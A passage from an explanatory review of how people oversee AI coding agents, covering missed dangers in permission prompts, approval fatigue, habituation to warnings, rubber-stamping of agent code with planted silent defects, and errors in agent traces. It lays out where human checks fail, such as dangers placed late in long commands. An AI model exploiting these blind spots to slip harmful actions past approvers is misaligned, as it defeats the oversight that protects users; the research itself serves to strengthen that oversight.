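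Each explanation describes a different way this developer could have missed `../photos`. They may have stopped reading at `npm install`. They may have kept reading but looked for more npm mistakes, and so checked `npm run lint` and `npm test` but not the folder names. Or they may have looked at `../photos` while still thinking about the correction. Asking people to read to the end would help in the first case but might do little in the other two.

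The second prompt gives the developer another chance to catch the deletion. In another experiment by Cain and colleagues, the search ended as soon as people found one target, and the display came back a little later without it. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start. A developer may get the same benefit by reading the corrected command from the beginning, but not by checking only the changed word.

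A catch rate based on refusals could also hide this failure. It would count the first "no" as a catch, even though the developer refused for an unrelated reason and allowed the deletion minutes later.

### First file, last file

Evidence about the effect of position in a text comes from code review, in which developers read a colleague's changes before adding them to a project. Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 219,476 sets of changes on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that files shown later received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests.

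They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers, who reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug that nobody had told them about. In one, the code gave no discount to customers at membership level 2, although the comment above it promised them 10%. In the other, a missing `break` statement applied a second surcharge to orders shipped to the UK. Fregnan's group renamed the files so that each bug came first for about half of the participants and last for the others:

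| Bug | Found in first file | Found in last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both bugs combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The odds of finding the missing discount were 64% lower when it came last. The difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether position has a modest effect on that kind of bug or none.

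Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have spent some of the extra time working out what the change was about. About three quarters said that a file's position hadn't affected whether they found the bugs, so reviewers who are tiring or hurrying towards the end apparently don't notice the difference.

The effect may be larger in ordinary work, because the experiment excluded the people who gave up soonest. Of the 372 people who opened it, Fregnan's group kept only those who finished, and dropped anyone who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review.

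The experiment showed no sign of satisfaction of search. Of the 52 people who found the missing discount, 26 (50%) also found the missing `break`, compared with 24 (44%) of the 54 who missed the discount. But good reviewers tend to find both bugs and poor ones neither, which could hide a small satisfaction-of-search effect. The two bugs were also about equally hard to find, unlike `npm install` and `../photos`.

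*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a much larger study, found a weaker relation between a file's position and later bugs. It followed 756,814 files from 330,343 sets of changes and checked whether each file was later involved in a bug fix. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Only very large changes have a thirtieth file, so the gap may partly reflect the size of the change. The measure is also crude, since it counts more than half of all files as faulty.

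Length was more clearly associated with attention. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files lowered them by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ is 0.40). However, files that received more comments weren't less likely to need a bug fix later, so a comment shows that someone looked at a file but is weak evidence that they would have caught its bugs.

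### Terms that nobody reads

Online terms of service, like permission prompts, appear when someone is trying to do something else, and "agree" is the quickest way to continue. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join NameDrop, an invented social network. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* puts the number of students at 543. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child.

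Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, enough to read roughly 210 words at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute. Of these students, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses. CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children* reports that 74% skipped the separate privacy policy. York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that in a follow-up study, 83.4% of people accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part.

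Agreement alone would be weak evidence that students hadn't read the clause, since no court would enforce it and a student who noticed it might have signed up for fun. The 98% figure and the 51 seconds spent on the terms are more convincing. The few who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms, although they may have read more because they were already suspicious. Students who felt overloaded with information read less, and many students saw the policies as a nuisance.

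An approver has better reasons to read than these students did, because a command is shorter and its effects are immediate. The study shows that people will accept a long text almost unread when they have to accept it to continue. It didn't compare a clause near the top with the same clause further down, so it doesn't show how much position matters for people who do start reading.

### If 2% of readers stop after each line

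A simple model shows how much position could matter. Suppose an agent asks to run a 40-line script and 2% of the people still reading stop after each line. To reach line 40, a person has to continue after each of the 39 lines before it, so the share who read it is 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. In general, if a share q stops after each line,

share who read line n = (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

| Readers who stop after each line | Read line 3 | Read line 10 | Read line 40 | Read line 100 |
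|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 91% | 68% | 37% |
| 2% | 96% | 83% | 45% | 14% |
| 5% | 90% | 63% | 14% | 0.6% |

Moving the dangerous line from line 40 to line 3 raises the share of approvers who read it from 45% to 96%. If 70% of those who read it recognise the danger and refuse, the share who catch it rises from 32% to 67%. The move also pushes other lines down, which matters if the script contains a second danger.

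Real readers don't stop at a steady rate. Suppose 45% of people read the whole script and 55% read none of it. Line 40 would still reach 45% of people, but line 3 would reach only the same 45%, so moving the danger there would gain nothing. The students who skipped NameDrop's privacy policy altogether resemble the 55%. Many approvers probably fall somewhere in between, so the real gain from moving a danger to the top is likely smaller than in the model.

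People also jump around when they read code. Fregnan and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Busjahn and colleagues in which people did this more with code than with ordinary prose. Other research, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found that 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical file order, often to start with the largest changes. An approver may go straight to `rm` wherever it is, or glance at the last line because it is next to the buttons. Approvers probably also stop more often at natural breaks, such as a blank line or the bottom of the screen. Researchers would need to record where approvers look to predict who will read a particular line, and to test layouts designed to counter truncation.

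### When stopping makes sense

An approver gives one answer for the whole request, so they can safely stop reading once they find something bad enough to refuse it permanently. A radiologist can't do this, because a patient with two tumours needs treatment for both. Stopping is also harmless when nothing in the unread part could do damage, for example because the agent is confined to a sandbox containing only copies.

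Otherwise, reading the next line is worth the time when

(chance that the danger is on that line) × (chance of catching it there) × (harm) > (cost of reading the line)

Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a danger, equally likely to be on any of its 40 lines. The chance that a given line contains it is one in 40,000. If reading a line takes a second and the approver would recognise and refuse the danger 70% of the time, reading the line saves time on average only if the harm would take more than about 57,000 seconds, or 16 hours, of work to repair. Rebuilding a deleted `dist` takes a few minutes, while replacing the shop's only product photographs could take weeks. It can therefore be reasonable to skim a script that can touch only build files but a mistake to skim one that can reach the rest of the disk.

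Finding nothing so far is a poor reason to stop reading. If one dangerous line is equally likely to be anywhere in 40,000 lines, reading 39 harmless ones only raises the chance that line 40 is dangerous from one in 40,000 to one in 39,961. The unread part may be riskier than this calculation assumes, because people can deliberately arrange text to hide a danger. Finding a small fault is a worse reason to stop, since an agent that misread one instruction may have misread another.

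People's search habits seem to suit the common case better than the dangerous one. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) ran ten experiments with untrained searchers and concluded in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"* that people who have found one target tend to miss another when they think a particular target is unlikely and are under pressure to be efficient. Their example is an airport screener who finds a water bottle and then misses a box cutter in the same bag. Most bags with a water bottle contain no box cutter, so a screener who stops searching after finding the bottle will usually be right. But the screener makes a mistake by clearing the whole bag after searching only part of it, and an approver makes the same mistake by clicking "yes" to a command they have half read. An approver who doesn't want to read the rest can refuse and ask the agent to split the command into shorter ones.

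## Do approvers become less careful as requests repeat?

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People often call such a decline "approval fatigue". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term doesn't identify the cause of the decline. At least four causes could contribute, and a remedy for one may not address another.

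### Four causes with one name

Suppose a developer has approved 50 harmless requests since breakfast when the long build command arrives, with `../photos` in the middle. After hours of watching the agent, their attention may have drifted. Psychologists call the fall in detection during a long watch for rare signals the vigilance decrement. Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, can affect even someone who is wide awake, because the prompt is so familiar that they barely look at it. Learned rarity means that the developer has come to expect safe requests after seeing 50 of them, so an odd-looking folder name isn't enough to make them refuse. Or the developer may be saving effort on purpose, because a release is due at noon and careful reading has never yet turned up a problem.

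These causes predict different responses to a break, a redesigned prompt and a run of dangerous requests:

| Cause | Half-hour break | New look or wording | Sudden run of dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Catch rate recovers | Little change, unless the novelty rouses the approver | Little change, unless something alerts the approver |
| Habituation | Partial recovery | Recovery if the approver notices the change | No improvement while the prompts look the same |
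| Learned rarity | No change | No change | Catch rate rises once the approver learns of the danger |
| Saving effort | No change if the deadline stays the same | Improvement if the prompt becomes quicker to read | Closer reading once the approver learns that skimming is costly |

An approver who misses every request in the run and never hears about it learns nothing from it. Learning that danger is rare and wanting to save effort predict similar behavior here, but a deadline can distinguish between them because it gives approvers a reason to read less without changing how common they think danger is. In practice the two probably reinforce each other, since someone who expects no danger has more reason to save effort.

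### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces this research to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British Air Force radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer and report when it occasionally took a double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long.

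*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that detection had clearly declined after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a line such as "Please review carefully" probably would not help a tired approver.

### What changes during a long watch

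Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people keeping watch lose sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell targets from non-targets, or adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before reporting a target. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), which Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for one that was slightly larger. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a target. Correct detections and false alarms both tended to fall over time. Sensitivity didn't change, but the criterion became stricter, especially when targets were rare.

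In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity properly. For example, suppose sensitivity (d′) stays at 4 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The catch rate falls from 84% to 69%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.13% to 0.02%. In 200 trials without a target, a researcher will usually see no false alarms at either criterion, and may wrongly conclude that sensitivity has fallen.

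People may also stop paying attention for a while, such as when they look away or think about something else. During such a lapse, they neither catch targets nor raise false alarms. When researchers reanalysed a large recent data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence of lapses and no longer found evidence of lost sensitivity.

Learning that targets are rare also contributes to the vigilance decrement. People tend to start a watch expecting more targets than they get, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies found strong support for this explanation. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single cause explains the decrement and that several often operate together.

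Permission prompts stay in view, unlike the brief signals on Mackworth's clock, and that difference probably matters a great deal. In a 1971 review, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection falls over time for brief signals but not for signals that stay in view. A developer who switches between prompts and other work also isn't keeping a continuous watch. In one experiment with the clock, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection.

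The vigilance decrement is therefore probably not the main reason approvers miss dangers in ordinary coding. It may matter more for someone who spends a whole shift answering requests from many agents, although even then each request would stay on the screen.

### Habituation to security warnings

Approvers who take in less of each prompt as requests repeat have habituated. This happens without awareness, so asking people how carefully they read can't measure it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, distinguishes habituation from habit, which is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as clicking "yes" the moment a prompt appears. An approver can have both habituated and formed a habit.

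Habituation can start almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with later viewings. The effect was weaker for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people over five consecutive days, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each and rated how serious they were. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared with an added symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers also showed new pictures of ordinary software as a comparison, to separate habituation from general tiredness.

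Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 places during each three-second viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention fell less for the varied warnings and partly recovered overnight. The experiment didn't measure whether people acted less safely, and someone can respond correctly to a familiar warning after only a glance.

In a field experiment that addressed that gap, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks. They used their own Android phones and an app store that Vance's group had built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had to refuse any app that requested permission to delete their photos, charge purchases to their credit card, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They first passed a quiz on these rules and were warned in the instructions that they could lose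 course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

| Permission warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Changed its appearance (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by only 2.7% when warnings looked the same and 1.2% when they varied. But the average student saw about 71 warnings. Over that many, the model implies that a refusal rate of 87% would fall to about 50% with identical warnings and 74% with varied ones, close to the observed 55% and 76%. An approver may therefore become much less careful over a few weeks without noticing a change from one day to the next.

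Students learning that risky warnings were rare can't easily explain the decline, because about 37% of the warnings were risky throughout. But none of the risky apps did any harm, so students may have learned that ignoring a warning was safe. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" explanation and reply that it applied equally to both groups. That is a good argument that it didn't cause the 21-point difference between the groups at the end. The 11-point fall among students who saw varied warnings could still come from habituation, the lack of harm or a wish to finish the task.

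Students also refused more risky apps after a day or more without warnings, as habituation predicts. This evidence is weaker because the effect was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The published analysis leaves out the refusal rate for safe apps, so it can't show whether students became worse at telling risky apps from safe ones or just less willing to refuse.

A permission prompt usually shows a different command each time, but the box around the command stays the same, and people can easily overlook new text in a familiar box. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Anthropic's test similarly replaced the text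 of an ordinary prompt with a dangerous command.

### Warnings that people obey

Browser data contradict the claim that people always click through warnings. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, used data collected by Firefox and Chrome to see how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Some warned of malware or phishing, and others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's security certificate. Bitdefender's *users more aware of browser security warnings study finds* quotes the paper's figure for Chrome's SSL warnings, the highest of the four:

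| Warning | Share clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox, malware and phishing | About 10% |
| Chrome, malware and phishing | About 25% |
| Firefox, SSL | About 33% |
| Chrome, SSL | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt conclude that a warning's design can have a tremendous effect on what people do. The gap between the two SSL warnings fits this conclusion, but the browsers may also have had different kinds of users and shown the warnings in different situations. Clicking through isn't always a mistake, since a site with a faulty certificate may be harmless.

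People heeded even Chrome's SSL warning about 30% of the time, while Claude Code's users refused about 7% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 3% by August. Most of that difference is probably because browsers show a warning when they detect a possible problem, whereas many agents ask permission before routine commands. If Firefox asked permission to open every page, its users would soon stop reading the prompt.

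### What developers say about repeated prompts

In a survey that Salerno and colleagues based on interviews from June to August 2026, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share may well be higher, because people don't notice habituation and may not want to admit carelessness. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and social media, so the results may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agents.

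One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Habituation could explain both accounts, but so could having learned that dangerous requests are rare.

Other interviewees' reasons sound more like a deliberate choice to save effort. One said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Another often approves requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". A third said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would read nothing and test the result later, though they were talking about reviewing the agent's work in general.

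One interviewee who read each request before deciding called the process exhausting. The same person had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. If approvers become less careful because they learn that danger is rare, stories that make it seem more common should make them more careful.

Of the practitioners, 76.6% also say they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% say they do so when a request is unexpected. This suggests that they choose where to focus rather than becoming less attentive overall. But that can't protect against `../photos` if the approver sees only a routine build command and doesn't recognize the request as risky.

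Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The survey took place in August and September 2026, with 124 developers recruited through social media and referrals and 79 through the research platform Prolific. These 203 remained after the researchers removed nearly two thirds of 583 responses, mainly because people had finished implausibly fast.

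Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If people became less careful only because they had learned that dangerous requests are rare, those who had heard of incidents should have been more careful. But hearing about someone else's accident may have little influence on a developer whose own agent has behaved well for months.

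Wu and colleagues also propose, as a hypothesis for future studies, that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. Their survey didn't test this because it asked each person only once about their usual habits. They also hypothesize that developers read permission prompts less closely if they watch the agent's output and interrupt it. If so, some apparent fatigue is a shift to a different kind of supervision.

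### Which causes can the agent data tell apart?

Anthropic's figures can't separate the four causes. As a session goes on, the tester has worked longer, seen more prompts that look alike and approved more safe commands, and is probably keener to finish. Anthropic hasn't reported any test that gave people a break, changed the prompt's appearance or planted several dangers in a row. Testers with long sessions may also have differed from the others to begin with. Auto mode's steady catch rate at least suggests that the later dangerous commands weren't harder to recognise.

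The testers' false-alarm rate, which is how often they refused safe commands, would help narrow down the causes. If testers had become less willing to refuse any command but could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones, learned rarity would be a good candidate. If they refused safe and dangerous commands equally often, they had probably stopped reading, though this wouldn't show whether the reason was habituation or saving effort.

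In Yan's study, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't improve people's decisions. This is only weak evidence about the effect of repeated prompts, because the sessions were short and people who knew that a model had sorted the actions may have relied on its sorting. The result doesn't rule out an effect after 50 prompts or several weeks.

Of the four causes, saving effort has the most direct support in research on agents. Developers say they do it, especially under time pressure, and they check requests more carefully when they seem risky. Habituation has the best experimental evidence, but that evidence comes from studies of security warnings. A developer who blames a deadline for a careless approval may also have habituated. Learned rarity is plausible because nearly all requests are safe, but no study has varied the share of dangerous requests and measured how approvers respond.

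A better experiment would have all participants answer 50 ordinary prompts, then randomly assign them to five groups. One group would continue as before, one would take a half-hour break, one would get prompts that looked different, one would see several planted dangers with feedback, and one would be told they had plenty of time left. Every group would then review the same new dangerous command mixed in with safe ones. If only the change in appearance raised the catch rate, habituation would be the likely cause. Extra time would mainly help people who had been saving effort.

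Until someone runs such a test, removing harmless prompts seems more likely to help than redesigning the box or enforcing breaks. Approvers would see fewer prompts, have more time for each and find danger in a larger share of them, which should help with all four causes. That share will rise only if the filter removes safe requests without also removing most of the dangerous ones.

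## Do people check long agent work before they accept it?

Letting an agent finish a larger piece of work before someone reviews it can reduce the number of permission prompts people see. Most people check such work before they accept it, but they often choose checks that can't reveal the fault. In the most detailed study so far, programmers went beyond the required checks in 92% of the tasks where an agent's code contained a hidden defect, but they fixed only 39% of those defects.

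Reviewing finished work also protects against fewer kinds of harm than approving each action. A reviewer can reject faulty code, but can't restore photographs the agent deleted while writing it.

### What would show rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving something without checking it in a way that could have revealed a fault. As with single commands, a high approval rate isn't evidence of rubber-stamping. To detect it, researchers usually have to plant faults, and they also need a record of what the reviewer did before accepting the work.

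Suppose an agent adds a newsletter form to the web shop and, in the same change, a project script named `clean` that deletes `../photos`. The developer runs the project's tests, which pass, tries the form in a browser, where it works, and accepts the change. Neither check could have revealed the deletion, because neither runs or displays `clean`, so the developer approved the script unexamined despite making an effort to check the change.

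Another developer might open the script, read `../photos` and wrongly assume that the folder holds copies, even though that check could have revealed the danger. Both developers miss the same planted fault, so a researcher who counts only misses can't distinguish between them. The researcher also needs to know what each developer checked and which of those checks could have exposed the fault.

### Defects that pass the tests

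*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closest to meeting this standard. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short programming tasks in Python. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, a named piece of code that does a single job, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. Before they handed the work over, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

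Each participant had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a "silent" defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and produced a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants learned how their three solutions had actually done.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). The rate was 28% in the first round and 51% in the second. It ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

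Beginner programmers resolved about 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants with more experience of using agents did no better than the rest. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a similar advantage for expertise when 20 professionals used an agent to complete a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's output closely, but they finished less of the test.

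### Checks that could not find the defect

Dissanayake's group reconstructed how far each participant got with each silent defect, using their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and the edits they made:

| How far the participant got | Tasks | Defect resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | No |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | No |
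| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 | No |
| Produced evidence, recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
| Resolved the defect without a targeted test | 2 | Yes |

A task about billing shows why so many checks failed. The function had to add up a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

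| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Someone who runs only the first two tests sees correct answers and has no reason to doubt the code. The second test is sensible, since the task involves cancelled charges. But only the third test exposes the defect, and to think of it, a person has to ask what could go wrong with refunds.

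In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, participants ran no test that could have exposed it. These cases fit the definition of rubber-stamping, even though participants checked more than the rules required in 28 of them. The true number of rubber-stamping cases may be lower, because someone can read the faulty line and miss the problem without leaving a trace in the records.

When participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases (about 74%). Giving everyone the right test might not raise the success rate that high, because the participants who thought of it themselves may have been better programmers or already suspicious, and others might not interpret the result as well.

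Many participants asked the agent to do part of the checking. One pasted the task's instructions into a message and told the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs that often break code). Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Such tests can be useful if the person understands what they cover. Otherwise, the person may not notice if the agent left refunds out of both the function and its tests. The study used a controlled agent with planted defects, so it can't show how often a current agent would find its own mistake when asked.

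The participants also had little to lose. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that more serious work would have received more checking. The testers who approved Anthropic's planted commands may also have checked less because little was at stake.

### Confident and wrong

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) with an unresolved silent defect. Their average rating was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). A team that gave a second review only to work its developers rated 3 or lower would re-examine nine of the 43 defective solutions.

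Learning the results of the first round didn't correct this. Average confidence on the tasks with silent defects fell from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were somewhat more informative. The average rating was 4.14 when participants caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. The ratings were also of little use for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves higher didn't spend more time on the tasks or run more tests.

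Time on task differed more clearly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into fixing the defect, so the gap doesn't show that spending longer would help. When participants resolved a defect, they also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer would therefore probably learn very little about how carefully people review work by counting their keystrokes and clicks. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find the defect.

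### After a visible failure

Before this experiment, Dissanayake's group interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they accepted its output without much thought. One recalled that when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, it "snapped me out of it". So the experiment tested whether a visible defect made people more careful with the next task.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A test that compared participants rather than single tasks gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance.

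The 11 tasks came from only six people, so one weak programmer could account for two of the ten misses. Even if the tasks were independent, the true rate behind the 9% could be as high as about 40%. The published totals are also slightly inconsistent. According to the paper, participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that followed a visible one, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and the data hardly support a stronger claim.

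They also compared all silent defects before a visible failure with all those after one, and found almost no difference (39% and 40%). This isn't strong evidence against an effect, because each participant got the same order in both rounds. Half of the "before" tasks were therefore in the second round, when the participant had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

Participants made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but in the second round their checks produced evidence of the defect more often (57% of tasks, up from 42%) and they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%). Practice may explain part of this improvement, because every participant received the feedback and there was no comparison group without it. One participant, on learning that a solution they thought was fine had failed, suspected that the questions contained traps. Developers at work rarely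 get a report on the defects they let through an hour earlier, and they have less reason to suspect a trap.

### Reviewers who see many agent changes

Evidence from real projects comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The data covered about seven months of 2025 and public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). From these, Yu's group took the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts, from earliest to latest:

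| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(The third row follows by subtraction.)

Reviewers approved more and wrote less as they gained experience, though not all of them did. Between the first and second half of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

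Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these figures best. But they had no measure of the quality of the code, and the agents received updates during the period. Better code would raise approvals even if reviewers stayed equally careful. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all sound changes and 5% of faulty ones, and then either the code improves or the reviewer becomes careless:

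| | Share of submitted changes that are sound | Faulty changes approved | Overall approval rate | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 51% | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Later, if the code improves | 83% | 5% | 42% | 2% |
| Later, if the reviewer becomes careless | 51% | 34% | 42% | 40% |

Both explanations produce the same rise in approvals, but the project becomes much safer under one and much more dangerous under the other. With these invented figures, the code would have to improve greatly to explain the whole rise, so a mixture of the two is plausible.

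The 22% drop in comments could mean that reviewers inspected the code less closely or that the code got better. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But a comment on a line usually points out a problem, so careful reviewers would also comment less if the code improved. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also reduced their comments most, which both explanations predict.

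Yu's group compared the agents' pull requests with 6,618 by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 31% of the agents' pull requests and 38% of those by people. The approval rate for agents' pull requests had risen to 42% by July, while the rate for people's had fallen to 29% by June. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient towards everyone, but the comparison can't show whether they were checking agents' work less carefully or the agents were writing better code.

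For individual reviewers, the number of agent changes they had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did. This is the best argument that new agent versions don't fully explain the approvals. It isn't conclusive, because reviewers gain experience as time passes. Some may also have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them, in which case the code they received would improve as they gained experience.

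Waiting time is also an ambiguous measure. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. That time includes the hours before the reviewer started reading, so the rise may mean only that requests sat longer in a queue. To find out whether reviewers had become careless, researchers would have to check a sample of the approved changes for faults, or plant faults and see whether reviewers caught them.

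### Reading the agent's own account

When an agent does work such as online shopping or research, the reviewer often sees a trace, a record of the agent's plan, its steps and the pages it visited. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in these traces, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser and asks for approval before taking actions it can't undo.

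In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten collections of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an annual aquarium pass. These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the agent, and they aren't miss rates because they don't count the errors people noticed and corrected along the way.

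In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant needed to check the cart, which was evidence independent of the agent's account, because reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped.

The failed recipe searches had a different cause. In most of them, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was on the screen. A trace lists only what an agent did, so the reader has to work out what it should have done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that people need help reviewing what the agent didn't find and which sources it never opened.

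Participants found the traces long, repetitive and tiresome to return to after doing something else, but shortening them also caused a problem. In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge whether the answer to a finished task was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's overall process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A reasonable plan can still contain a badly executed step, just as the long build command is a sensible way to rebuild a shop but also deletes its photographs.

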